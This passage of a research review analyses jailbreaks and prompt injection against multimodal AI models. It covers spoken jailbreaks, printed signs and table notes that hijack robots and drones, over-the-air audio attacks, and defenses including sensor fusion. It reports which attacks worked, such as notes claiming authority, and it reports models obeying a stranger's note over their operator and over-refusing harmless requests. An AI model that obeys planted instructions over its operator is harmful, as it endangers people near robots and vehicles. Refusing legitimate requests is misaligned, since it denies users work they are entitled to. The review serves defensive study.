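| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 0.62 | No limit | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | 0.83 | No limit | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | 0.94 | No limit | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | 0.68 | No limit | 0.21 |

The measured scores satisfy the bound where it applies. Attacks outside its scope were considerably less effective in speech. ReNeLLM relies heavily on formatting, much of which is lost when a synthetic voice reads the text.

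This is encouraging for the theory but not a strict test. The team compressed the representations to 15 dimensions to get stable estimates. Discarding information can only make two distributions more alike, so the true divergence may be larger than the estimate. Two models and three attacks are also too few to show that δ generally predicts how well an attack carries over.

#### Attacks that exist only in sound

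The bound compares a text with a spoken version of the same text. It doesn't limit attacks with no text counterpart, such as an unusual voice or a distorted recording, because these may make the representations of the speech and the text differ more.

It is unclear how much such attacks add. Chen and colleagues found that three text jailbreaks read aloud had average scores of 0.45 to 0.70 across five models, while four methods designed for audio averaged 0.23 to 0.62. The same three jailbreaks scored higher as text, at 0.71 to 0.87, so an attacker who can send text has little reason to use audio. An attacker limited to audio could still develop a jailbreak on another model and play it to the target. The best of the three averaged 0.71 across four targets when used this way.

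Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* and got a different ranking when they tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests using only audio.

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% |
| Explicit jailbreak wording, read aloud | 17.6% |
| Harmful request among harmless material | 16.5% |
| Request in a fictional or similar context | 37.6% |
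| Best of 20 changes to the recording | 22.3% |
| Best of 20 changes to the voice or language | 45.8% |

In both studies, the more successful type of attack was also allowed more attempts. Feng and colleagues allowed 20 variations in sound for each request but only one rewording. Chen and colleagues let the text attacks revise their wording over many rounds, while the audio methods had at most ten variations. If a plain spoken request had an independent 7.1 percent chance of success each time, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 77 percent of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the actual figure would be lower. But without a test of 20 plain recordings, we can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of repeated attempts. Some of the variations also changed the spoken language, which changes the words as well as the sound.

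The results from Feng and colleagues show that a model's good record on plain spoken requests doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist someone who persists. The study included no typed requests, so it can't show whether safety training works less well on speech than on text.

### When refusals carry over, so do jailbreaks

The alignment curse and the gaps in refusal are compatible because they describe models with different degrees of coupling between modalities. A model with weak coupling may not apply its safety training on text to images or recordings, which leaves gaps in refusal. Strong coupling lets vulnerabilities spread from one modality to another, but it also lets fixes carry over.

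The same formula implies that fixing a jailbreak in text should also weaken its spoken version. If a model gives unsafe output with probability 0.02 in text and δ is 0.02, the probability in speech is at most 0.12. Chen and colleagues found that the divergence could be small for plain harmful requests, which the models refused in both modalities, as this account predicts. A more direct test would be to fix a weakness in text and then measure the effect in speech, which they didn't do.

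Weak coupling isn't always dangerous. InteractiveOmni had the largest divergences in the table above, but its average score for plain requests rose only from 0.07 in text to 0.09 in speech. Jailbreaks were less than half as effective in speech as in text. A jailbreak often depends on precise wording, and a model that handles speech poorly may not understand it well enough for it to work. This protection could disappear as the model gets better at understanding speech.

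For speech, the evidence mostly supports strong coupling when the harm is in the words. Plain refusals carry over, and so do many text jailbreaks. Coupling is weaker when the risk is in the voice, and it can differ between tasks within one model. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's refusals carried over to speech, but it lost most of its protection of credentials. A value of δ measured on one set of requests is therefore not enough to certify the whole model.

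Images don't consistently fit either description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated typed and displayed instructions almost alike, while LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 treated them very differently. Azulay and colleagues' results vary by attack even within one model, which suggests that coupling depends on how much the model has to infer. None of these image studies estimated δ, so this is an interpretation of the models' behavior, not a test of the bound.

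For video, the gap between frames and full videos suggests weak coupling, at least in four small open models. It is too early to say whether this holds for the leading commercial models. Kang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini also became more vulnerable with more clips, but those models are also small, and older than the current ones.

### What multimodal safety training has changed

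A developer can try to close these gaps by including images, sound and video in safety training. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares three versions of one such method, which train models on text, on images or on a mixture of the two. Training on images protected every model best, with attack success 4 to 7 percentage points lower than after mixed training. Training on text left models exposed to attacks through images.

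The paper attributes this to text training changing only the language model, not the visual pathway. That can't be the whole explanation, since the language model also processes the visual pathway's output. The versions also differed in more than modality. The images showed threatening subjects and were meant to make the model generally more cautious, while the mixed version added explicit refusals. So the result is good evidence that text training can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that developers should leave text out.

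Safety training on several modalities can also help protect a model in one that the training left out. The method in *SafeNexus* (2026) strengthens the parts of a model that respond to harmful content in text, images and audio alike. It used no video, but attacks succeeded noticeably less often on tests that included video. *OmniGuard* (2025) reports similar transfer for a guardrail model, a separate model that judges whether content is safe. Both results suggest that a model can learn to recognize harm whatever the form of the input, but that training on text alone may not be enough.

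A well-known attack that displays requests as writing in an image still often works on some fairly recent models, though others mostly resist it. In *Beyond Text* (2025), plain text requests rarely worked, but the image attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on Llama 4 models for one category of weapons-related requests and 9.1 percent of the time on a more general set. Azulay and colleagues later tried the same attack on six newer models. It succeeded on 46 percent of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49 percent to the larger Qwen model, but on no more than about 11 percent to the other four. The two studies used different requests and judges, so comparing their figures can't show whether commercial training has improved.

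Developers have published little about their safety work on speech models. Savoldi and colleagues examined the documentation of 38 speech models, and only 11 had a safety evaluation described in enough detail to identify the languages covered. Nearly all of those evaluations were in English alone. In the team's own tests, fully unsafe answers were about twice as common in the other four languages (10.0 percent) as in English (5.1 percent). Phi-4-Multimodal had one of the most thorough safety reports but still gave harmful or borderline answers to as many as 44 percent of requests. Qwen3-Omni, also an open model, did nearly as well as the commercial models.

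A model that refuses more often in a new modality may also refuse more harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio models on spoken questions that resemble harmful ones but are harmless. Three models refused between about 42 and 69 percent of them, depending on the model and the voice. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8 percent when the voice was male and 41.8 percent when it was female, although the words were the same.

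Feng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a cautionary instruction to their ten models without retraining them. Average attack success fell from 24.5 to 6.4 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1 to 46.1 percent. A developer who reports only the drop in attack success could make a model that refuses almost half of harmless requests look like a success in audio safety.

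## What does acting in the physical world cost an attacker?

In nearly all the tests of safety training on images, speech and video, researchers uploaded files, so the model received exactly what they had made. An attacker targeting a robot's camera or a smart speaker's microphone has to get the signal across a road or a room first, which is harder in several ways.

| Constraint | Attacking a sensor | Uploading a file |
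|---|---|---|
| Distance | Sound weakens and writing looks smaller | None |
| Noise, light and weather | They change, often unpredictably | None |
| Angle | A sign may be unreadable from the side, and a laser has to hit its target | None |
| Timing | The sensor has to be active when the signal arrives | The user picks the moment |
| Equipment | Anything from a sheet of paper to a laser spoofer that costs over $1,000 | A phone or computer |
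| Presence | The attacker has to go there or leave something behind, and someone may see him | None |
| Attempts | Often one or a few | As many as the service allows |

An attacker using a chat service faces far fewer limits than one spoofing a sensor, although the service can still interfere by compressing images, limiting requests or closing the attacker's account.

The limit on repeated attempts may matter most. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, point out that a digital attacker can keep changing an input and watching the response, while a physical attacker may get little or no chance to do so because repeated attempts cost money and attract attention. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts, which gives the digital attacker a large advantage.

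A physical attacker can recover some of this advantage by rehearsing. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker knows a robot's task and standing instructions and can query the same model beforehand. This is plausible if the robot runs on a commercial model that anyone can use for a small fee. The attacker still has to guess what the camera will see during the attack, but he doesn't have to learn everything from failed attempts in public.

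A third party can also avoid acting in the physical world if the user uploads the third party's material. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) added unwanted sounds and spoken instructions to recordings given to five models. No model resisted every type of attack. GPT-4o's audio version was almost unaffected by biased remarks in a recording, but it was among the worst at ignoring an inserted instruction, where the best and worst models differed by more than 90 percentage points.

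### Sound across a room

In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) played attack sounds through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone to test how much of an audio attack survives in a real room. The room was ten meters long and had an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and murmurs of conversation and traffic from outside.

The paper considers two attackers. One controls all of the model's audio input. The other can only add a sound after the user has finished speaking, without knowing in advance what the user will ask. The second attack is a prompt injection, since a third party overrides an honest user's request, though the paper calls both attacks jailbreaks.

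The team tested the second attacker on eight open models at three distances. The attack counted as a success if the model answered an ordinary question with a particular rude refusal. The table gives the range across models, with the average in brackets.

| Distance | Success per try | Questions on which it worked at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter | 66–84% (78%) | 94–100% (99%) |
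| 2 meters | 40–68% (60%) | 40–92% (81%) |
| 3 meters | 22–44% (37%) | 30–70% (60%) |

The same kind of attack worked nearly 100 percent of the time when the team sent it as a file, so sending it through three meters of air cut its success rate per try by more than half. The paper emphasizes a success rate of 30 to 70 percent at three meters, but that figure allows ten tries.

Repeated tries would help an attacker in the room less than the usual formula for independent attempts predicts. If every try at three meters had an independent 37 percent chance of success, ten tries would have produced at least one success on about 99 percent of the questions. The actual figure was 60 percent. The failures must have clustered, with the attack failing every time on some questions and working fairly often on others.

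The position of the loudspeakers also mattered. When the user's voice and the attack came from opposite sides of the phone, each a meter away, the attack worked at least once on every question put to the model Qwen-Audio. It worked on 70 percent of the questions when both came from the same side.

These results concern disruption more than harmful content. Chen and colleagues note that forcing a model to output one fixed sentence is easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, and that safety training rarely covers fixed-sentence attacks. They also tested harmful requests over the air on Qwen-Audio, with an attacker who controlled the whole prompt. At two meters, 88 percent of the requests worked at least once in ten tries. This shows that over-the-air jailbreaks are possible, but a jailbreaker would need to play audio through the air only if the device had no other input, as with a smart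 speaker.

The commercial model GPT-4o-Audio resisted the attacks much better. The team sent it audio files of sounds computed on the open models. None of the sounds made it produce harmful content, but they forced the rude refusal at least once in ten tries on 13 to 34 percent of questions, depending on which open model the team had used. The success rate would probably be lower if an attacker played the sounds across a room.

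A person in the room might also notice the attack. In a listening test, 30 people judged 83 percent of the undisguised attack recordings to contain a harmful instruction. Disguised versions were much harder to recognize, but the over-the-air tests used undisguised ones. The experiments therefore show that an attack can work across a room and that an attack can escape notice, but they don't show that one sound can do both.

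### Misleading signs

The simplest physical attack through a camera is prompt injection with a sign written on paper. Models that accept images can usually read text, so a robot that runs on one may treat the sign's words as instructions.

Burbano and colleagues tested such signs on three tasks: finding a particular police car with a drone, choosing a car's next action, and picking a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing. The drone images came from simulators, and the driving images were real street photographs to which the team digitally added signs. The paper's introduction reports attack success rates of up to 95.5 percent for finding the car, 81.8 percent for driving and 72.8 percent for landing, although its detailed results put the first figure at about 92 percent.

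A harder test used images that had played no part in preparing the signs. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |

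GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes when no sign was present. InternVL, a small open model, made them fairly often even then, so part of its apparent vulnerability was ordinary error. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's error rate by only about 18 points. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text.

They then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way. The correct command was to stop. GPT-4o ordered the vehicle forward 87.8 percent of the time with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5 percent with the sign beside it, and 4.3 percent with no sign. For InternVL, the corresponding figures were 54.3, 42.1, and 17.4 percent. The tests varied the lighting and the position of the obstacle, but they used a small vehicle in a hallway rather than on a road.

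GPT-4o's explanations are the most worrying part of the experiment. In one example, it identified the vehicle ahead and mentioned the risk of a collision, but still ordered the robot forward because of the sign. A spoofed sensor gives a car false data about the road, whereas here the model described the scene correctly but made the wrong decision. A second sensor that confirmed the obstacle would have added no new information, though an independent emergency brake might have stopped the robot.

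In simulation, the error also changed where the drone flew. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs when a sign there called it safe.

### Distance, angle, blur and darkness

Ling and colleagues measured how quickly signs stop working. They tested six models using a camera on a ground vehicle, and their attacker didn't know what the user would ask. An attack counted as a success if the model's output contained a particular word. The averages below are over the six models.

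| Condition | Easiest | Intermediate | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 93% at 1 meter | 77% at 3 meters | 23% at 5 meters |
| Viewing angle | 92% from the front | 71% at 45° | 15% at 60° |
| Blur from movement | 92% when clear | 77% | 41% when very blurry |
| Light | 91% by day | 89% at dusk | 86% at night |

Darkness had little effect on the attack, but it worked much less often from farther away or at a steep angle. GPT-4o followed the sign 93 percent of the time at one meter and 36 percent at five. At 60 degrees, no model followed it more than 31 percent of the time, so the paper's description of the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint is fair only up to about 45 degrees.

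Five meters is very close for a car, though a larger sign would be readable from further away. A vehicle driving toward a sign gets a better view of it with every frame. The attacker may therefore need the sign to work only briefly, unlike someone hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR, who has to keep the pedestrian hidden for as long as the danger lasts.

How readable people found the writing only roughly predicted the attack's success. Volunteers rated its readability 3 out of 5 both at night and at a 60-degree angle, but the attack's average success was 86 percent at night and 15 percent at the angle. These models evidently handled dim writing better than slanted writing.

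### Why readable words survive

A fine adversarial perturbation depends on small differences in brightness across thousands of pixels. A camera, printer or compression program also changes those pixels, and its changes can easily be as large as the perturbation. Once enough pixels change, the perturbation no longer has the effect the attacker intended.

Writing tolerates distortion much better. A letter covers many pixels and contrasts strongly with its background, so most of the pixels can change a little without turning it into another letter. If a letter disappears, a model can usually infer it from the rest of the word. Models have also been trained on a vast number of photographs of writing, taken in all sorts of conditions, so an attack that uses a sign relies on an ability their developers wanted them to have.

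In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) show how fragile fine noise can be. With full knowledge of a Qwen model, they computed noise that made an image-editing agent follow the attacker's plan 94.2 percent of the time. Saving the image as an ordinary compressed JPEG cut this rate to 3.6 percent. Even when they designed the noise to withstand compression, the rate fell from 94.2 to 8.0 percent. The test was entirely digital, so the noise did not also have to withstand printing, a camera lens or changing light.

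Larger patterns last longer but are harder to deploy. On the drone-landing task, Burbano and colleagues tried a conventional adversarial patch against LLaVA, an open model. A patch covering 5.5 percent of the image worked 10 percent of the time. One covering 64 percent, which few attackers could manage on a real drone's view, worked 40 percent of the time. Written signs still succeeded 62 to 80 percent of the time on the two drone tasks after the team added artificial rain to the images. The comparison is only approximate because the team tested the patches and the signs on different models.

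Audio attacks follow the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues computed their attack without allowing for the room's echoes, the third-party version never worked over the air, however loud they let the added sound be. An earlier attack based on fine changes to a recording also failed completely. But a jailbreak told as a story in plain speech worked about as well over the air as it did as a file. Rooms distort speech too, but people and models have both learned to cope with that.

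Having to act in the physical world largely reverses the bandwidth advantage that images give an attacker, because most of an image's millions of bits are lost in transmission, while the few hundred bits in a short sentence are preserved.

People can also read the sign, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Printing it in another language may hide its meaning from some of them, but this usually made it less effective in tests by Ling and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed English text 85 percent of the time and Chinese, French or Spanish text between 23 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-4o was an exception, following English text 95 percent of the time and text in the other languages 87 or 88 percent of the time.

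### A note on a robot's table

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) targeted a robot arm that sorted plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. The team photographed a real workspace with a printed note on the table and asked three models to plan the arm's next action. No arm moved in these tests. The team used 20 misleading notes, three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command, and ran each combination ten times.

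Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the notes in 29.4 percent of trials, GPT-4o in 27.0 percent and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 percent. A harmless greeting on the table never had this effect. The study had 5,670 trials, but the repeats used settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time, so the 180 combinations of note, layout and command per model are a better guide to how much evidence there is.

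The averages combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model. Notes that claimed to come from someone in charge or from a safety system worked 57 to 80 percent of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Surprisingly, Gemini followed more notes when the operator stated the arm's whole sorting rule (41.2 percent) than when the operator only named a basket (21.3 percent). The researchers suggest this is because a stated rule gives a note something to replace.

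In 99.9 percent of the 1,105 successful attacks, the accompanying explanation mentioned the note. The models understood what was on the table but treated a stranger's note as more authoritative than the operator's command.

Qwen seems to have been better than GPT-4o at rejecting the notes it mentioned, though its resistance may also partly reflect poor attention to the writing. Samarakoon and colleagues argue that inattention was the main reason and that Qwen complied whenever it did mention a note, but their figures don't support the second claim. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about 345 of the roughly 1,710 trials where the attack failed, and it complied in 90 trials. By the same calculation, GPT-4o complied about three times as often as it explicitly refused.

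Simple defenses worked well. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene cut successful attacks by 75 percent on GPT-4o and by about 99 percent or more on the other models. Asking the model in a separate query to check its plan against the original command cut them by 85 to 100 percent. Covering all the writing before the model received the image stopped every attack. None of these defenses harmed the sorting, but sorting plastic fruit requires no reading. A robot that handles medicines has to read the labels, so it could not ignore or cover all writing.

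### Telling useful signs from hostile ones

A robot outside a laboratory needs to obey some of the signs it passes. A road-closed sign should override a driver's instruction to go straight ahead, but an arrow on a billboard should have no effect. Chang and colleagues tested whether seven models could distinguish between these two kinds of sign.

The models mostly couldn't distinguish useful writing in their surroundings from writing they should have ignored. Many recognized the writing when asked but ignored it when planning, whether it was useful or not. Models that responded more to writing tended to respond to both kinds. In one demonstration, a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten warning of wet paint, then refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork.

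Filters that treated all embedded instructions as attacks blocked useful ones along with misleading ones. In an image-editing task, an agent based on GPT-4o followed 8 percent of misleading instructions and 56 percent of useful notices, such as copyright warnings. With such a filter, it followed none of either.

The team's defense splits the work into three queries. The model first lists any writing and symbols in the image, then judges whether they are a legitimate warning or an attempt to take over the task, and finally makes the plan. With this defense, the agent in the same task followed 1 percent of the misleading instructions and 99 percent of the useful notices. The results were similar for most of the other models, but DeepSeek's model followed only 38 percent of the useful notices. Three queries also take longer than one, which matters in a moving car.

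A hostile sign is harder to detect when it looks exactly like a useful one. Nothing in an image shows who put up a sign saying that the road is closed. The second query can catch a billboard that has nothing to do with driving, but it may miss a well-placed false road sign. The robot-arm study gives some reason to worry about this, because when its models checked their own plans, the attacks that still worked mostly used text presented as coming from an authority or a safety system. A careful robot should take that kind of text seriously.

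Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve this problem on a public street. A household can give its smart speaker a list of people to obey, but a car has to respond to road workers who aren't on any list, and self-driving cars already have trouble with workers who direct traffic. The researchers conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. A false road closure would often pass that test, but it would usually only delay the passengers. A sign that sends a car toward pedestrians should fail immediately.

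### What has happened outside laboratories

GPS spoofing has by far the largest record of real use among these attacks. It affected ships in Russia from 2016 on, and there is now extensive evidence from aviation. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports Georgia Tech research on spoofing at sea.

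These counts don't all measure the same thing. Interference includes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal without replacing it. Faulty equipment can also cause interference by accident. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an episode that affected seven ships near the port of Long Beach in January 2026. Such an episode is evidence of a disturbance, but it doesn't establish that someone meant to deceive the ships.

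Linking interference to a particular accident is harder still. RNTF mentions the MSC Antonia, which ran aground off the Saudi port of Jeddah in May 2025, and Aviation Week's *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* cites the 2026 crash of a King Air, a small propeller aircraft, as a reason for concern about GPS. Ships ran aground and aircraft crashed long before GPS spoofing existed, so establishing the cause requires an investigation of the accident itself.

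Most of the constraints on physical attackers hardly apply to GPS spoofing. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter can overpower them from far away without aiming at a specific target. Much of the interference also comes from armed forces, which have the equipment and less need to hide than a criminal would. Spoofing can affect many victims at once, with less effort per victim than a laser attack that has to hit a microphone through a window.

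Broadcasts have a similar advantage with voice assistants, because one recording can reach many living rooms at once. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a child's request for a dollhouse, and viewers reported that their Amazon speakers had tried to order one. That was an accident, but in April Burger King deliberately ran an advertisement that included a question for Google's assistant about a hamburger, and speakers in viewers' homes began to answer. The stunt was more annoying than harmful. Both incidents involved ordinary speech that anyone could hear. More elaborate methods, such as ultrasonic commands and lasers, are known mainly from demonstrations.

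The tests of misleading signs and over-the-air jailbreaks are also demonstrations. Some used commercial models, including GPT-4o, but the researchers attacked only their own robots and accounts. The tests show that deployed models have the weakness, but not how often anyone exploits it.

Counts of known incidents are a poor way to compare these risks because some attacks are much easier to detect than others. Ships and airliners continually broadcast their positions, so outsiders can notice when dozens of them suddenly appear in the wrong place. Conversations with an assistant are private, and a user who gets a strange answer may blame the model. A paper sign may leave no trace because the attacker can take it down afterwards.

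## Can one channel be used to check another?

A car can compare its camera with its LiDAR, and a language model could compare a picture with the accompanying question. If the car's sensors conflict, something is wrong, but control theorists have shown that the car can identify the false readings with certainty only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Comparison is less useful for a picture and a question, because they aren't two measurements of the same thing. In the best results so far, checking whether the two agreed helped much less than checking whether combining them made the model's prediction more certain.

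### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

Suppose that q sensors measure one vehicle, whose state is a short list of numbers such as its position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, write the readings as

y = C · x + e,

where x is the state, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds. For an intact sensor e is zero. For a corrupted sensor it can be anything, and the vehicle's software doesn't know which sensors are corrupted.

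Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can withstand every attack on s sensors only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2s sensors. Suppose that two states, A and B, differ on exactly 2s sensors. The vehicle is in state A, and the attacker makes s of those sensors report what they would report in state B. Half of the 2s sensors now fit A, half fit B, and the remaining sensors fit both. The software would receive the same readings if the vehicle were in state B and the attacker had corrupted the other half, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart.

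In a system with q sensors, two states can differ on at most q of them, so software can't in general recover the state once an attacker corrupts q/2 or more. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) give the same limit in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*.

Detecting an attack on sensors is easier than correcting their readings. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) treats the sensors as an error-correcting code, which adds spare symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damaged ones. If any q − θ of the q sensors are enough to determine the state, the readings for two different states differ on at least θ + 1 sensors. The software can then detect an attack on up to θ sensors, but it can correct the readings only if the attacker corrupted fewer than (θ + 1)/2 sensors. In the best case, each sensor could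 determine the whole state by itself, so θ = q − 1.

| Sensors (q) | Corrupted sensors the software can always notice | Corrupted sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |

Two thermometers in the same room might show 20 and 25 degrees. One is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third shows 20 and an attacker corrupted only one of the three, the temperature must be 20. If the attacker corrupted two and set both to 20, the conflict is still visible, but the majority is wrong. With five thermometers, three intact ones can outvote two corrupted ones. An attacker who controls every thermometer can set them all to the same false temperature, leaving no conflict to notice.

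Detecting a conflict may be enough for a smart speaker, because ignoring a doubtful command usually does little harm. A car on a highway has to keep steering, so it must also determine which sensor is right.

A system may also be impossible to monitor reliably even when most of its sensors are uncorrupted. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* gives an example of a system with five sensors that needs two of them to determine its state. If an attacker corrupts two, one sensor's reading can fit both of two possible states, while two fit only the first and two fit only the second. The true state then can't be recovered, even though fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, because the sensors overlap only partly in what they measure. The same partial overlap exists among a car's camera, LiDAR, radar and satellite receiver.

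Where recovery is possible, the software still has to find the intact sensors. In a simulation from the same paper, two of five sensors were false. The software ran a Kalman filter on each of the ten possible groups of three, and only the intact group passed the consistency test. With 15 sensors, five of them false, the number of groups rises to 3,003, although a smarter search took about a tenth of the time.

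The limit of one half applies to the worst possible attack, and a weaker attack can fail even when it corrupts more than half of the sensors. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, simulated a system in which four of six sensors gave false readings and still recovered its exact state. Each sensor could determine the state by itself after four readings, which gave six estimates. The two estimates from intact sensors matched, while the four false ones all differed from one another.

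To defeat this method, an attacker has to make false estimates match. Liu considers that very hard because it requires knowing how the system behaves and calculating readings that fit. But the 3D-printed traffic cone described earlier deceived a camera and a LiDAR consistently through its shape alone, so it would be risky to design a car on the assumption that false readings will contradict each other.

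### Finding the odd one out

A neural network that combines several inputs has no equation for what each input should contain, so it has to learn to recognize when the inputs agree. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, trained networks to do this with three inputs. For detecting objects on a road, the inputs were a camera image and two depth maps, one from LiDAR and one calculated from a pair of camera images. For recognizing actions in a kitchen, they were video frames, a record of movement between frames, and sound.

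The defense adds a small network that compares the three inputs and produces four probabilities: one for each input being the odd one out, and one for all three being intact. The main network then combines the inputs in four ways, three of which leave out one input. The final combination is

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ each leave out one input, e₄ uses them all, and o₁ to o₄ are the four probabilities. If the camera looks inconsistent, most of the weight goes to the combination without the camera.

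The team altered one input at a time, with full knowledge of the network and its defense. The table gives average precision for detecting cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the percentage of kitchen actions recognized correctly. Ordinary fusion scored 93.5 and 30.2 with unaltered inputs. The last column gives scores for a network trained on only the two intact inputs, which show roughly how well a perfect defense could do.

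| Task | Altered input | Ordinary fusion | With the defense | Two intact inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cars | Camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Detecting cars | LiDAR | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Detecting cars | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Kitchen actions | Video frames | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions | Movement | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |

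Ordinary fusion collapsed even with two of the three inputs intact, because the network had never learned to detect a bad one. The defense recovered most of the lost performance. Without an attack, it reduced car detection only from 93.5 to 90.6 and slightly improved recognition of kitchen actions.

The defense correctly identified the altered input 94 to 98 percent of the time for driving data, but only 73 to 89 percent of the time for kitchen video. When no kitchen input had been altered, it recognized this only 67 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that the three driving inputs largely repeat each other, whereas the sound of a kitchen reveals things that the picture doesn't. A difference between inputs is weaker evidence of an attack when they normally differ.

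The method also assumes that the attacker alters only one input. The researchers left attacks on several inputs, and attacks in the physical world, to future work. They reason that separate sensors seldom fail together, which is plausible for faults but less so for attacks. In their own driving setup, the camera image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras, so a printed pattern on the road might corrupt two of the three inputs at once.

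### A picture and a question don't have to agree

Vehicle sensors can be checked against each other because they observe the same world and should agree about it, but a picture and a question don't report the same fact. When someone photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, the question contains no information about the mushroom, and the photograph doesn't show that the person wants to eat it. The two are useful together because they provide different information.

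Agreement between text and image is a better test for captions than for questions, because a caption is supposed to describe its picture and a question need not. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a way to find poisoned examples in a collection of captioned pictures, where an attacker has planted mismatched pairs to corrupt a model in training. The method generates a new text representation from each picture, then compares how well the picture matches that text with how well it matches the original caption. A large gap suggests that the pair may be poisoned.

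Whether one channel can check another also depends on who supplies the inputs. A jailbreaker controls both the picture and the text, and doesn't need to falsify either. A harmful request with a matching picture is consistent, so a check designed to expose false data won't flag it.

A third party who controls only the picture resembles the sensor spoofer. Here the developer knows the user's question is intact, which is an advantage over having two thermometers that disagree, where either could be wrong. But the developer can infer little from the question about what the picture should contain, since a request like "Summarize this page" fits almost any page. An attacker can also tailor the instruction to the question the user is likely to ask, much as Hallyburton and colleagues matched false laser points to the camera image.

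A developer can instead compare the model's planned action with the user's request, which stopped most attacks in the robot-arm study. This works when the request is specific, but a request to deal with whatever is in an inbox would leave much less to check the action against.

### Harm that exists only in the combination

Some inputs are harmless separately but dangerous together. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of household chemicals with the question "What can I cook with this?" A helpful answer to the two together could poison someone, even if the person asking is a child who means no harm.

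A request is dangerous only when the question is about food and the picture shows something poisonous. Suppose that one question in ten is about food, one picture in a hundred shows something poisonous, and the two are unrelated. A filter that sees only the questions would have to block every question about food to be safe, and 99 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmless. A filter that sees only the pictures would have to block every picture of something poisonous, and 90 percent of those requests would be harmless.

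A mismatch between the text and the picture doesn't reliably reveal a harmful request, because harmless requests can also combine different subjects. Cooking and chemicals are different subjects, but so are a houseplant and a dog's health, and a pet owner may have a good reason to ask about them together. Attackers can also deliberately divide a harmful request between the text and the picture so that neither reveals it alone.

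The direct remedy is to judge both inputs together, as some guardrail models do. In *DefenSee*, Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) convert the picture, including any writing in it, into text, then have the protected model consider that text along with the user's prompt. The model judges whether the combined request is harmful, although they call this a consistency check. The defense cut attack success on the small model MiniGPT-4 to below 1.7 percent on one standard set of attacks. The much stronger GPT-4o described the pictures, so part of the improvement may come from its better understanding of them.

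### An early detector looked for too much agreement

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a detector for pictures containing noise computed to make a model comply with a harmful request. CIDER compares the picture with the text and treats too much similarity as suspicious. The team found that pictures with this noise resemble the request more closely than ordinary photographs do, because the noise carries some of the request's meaning.

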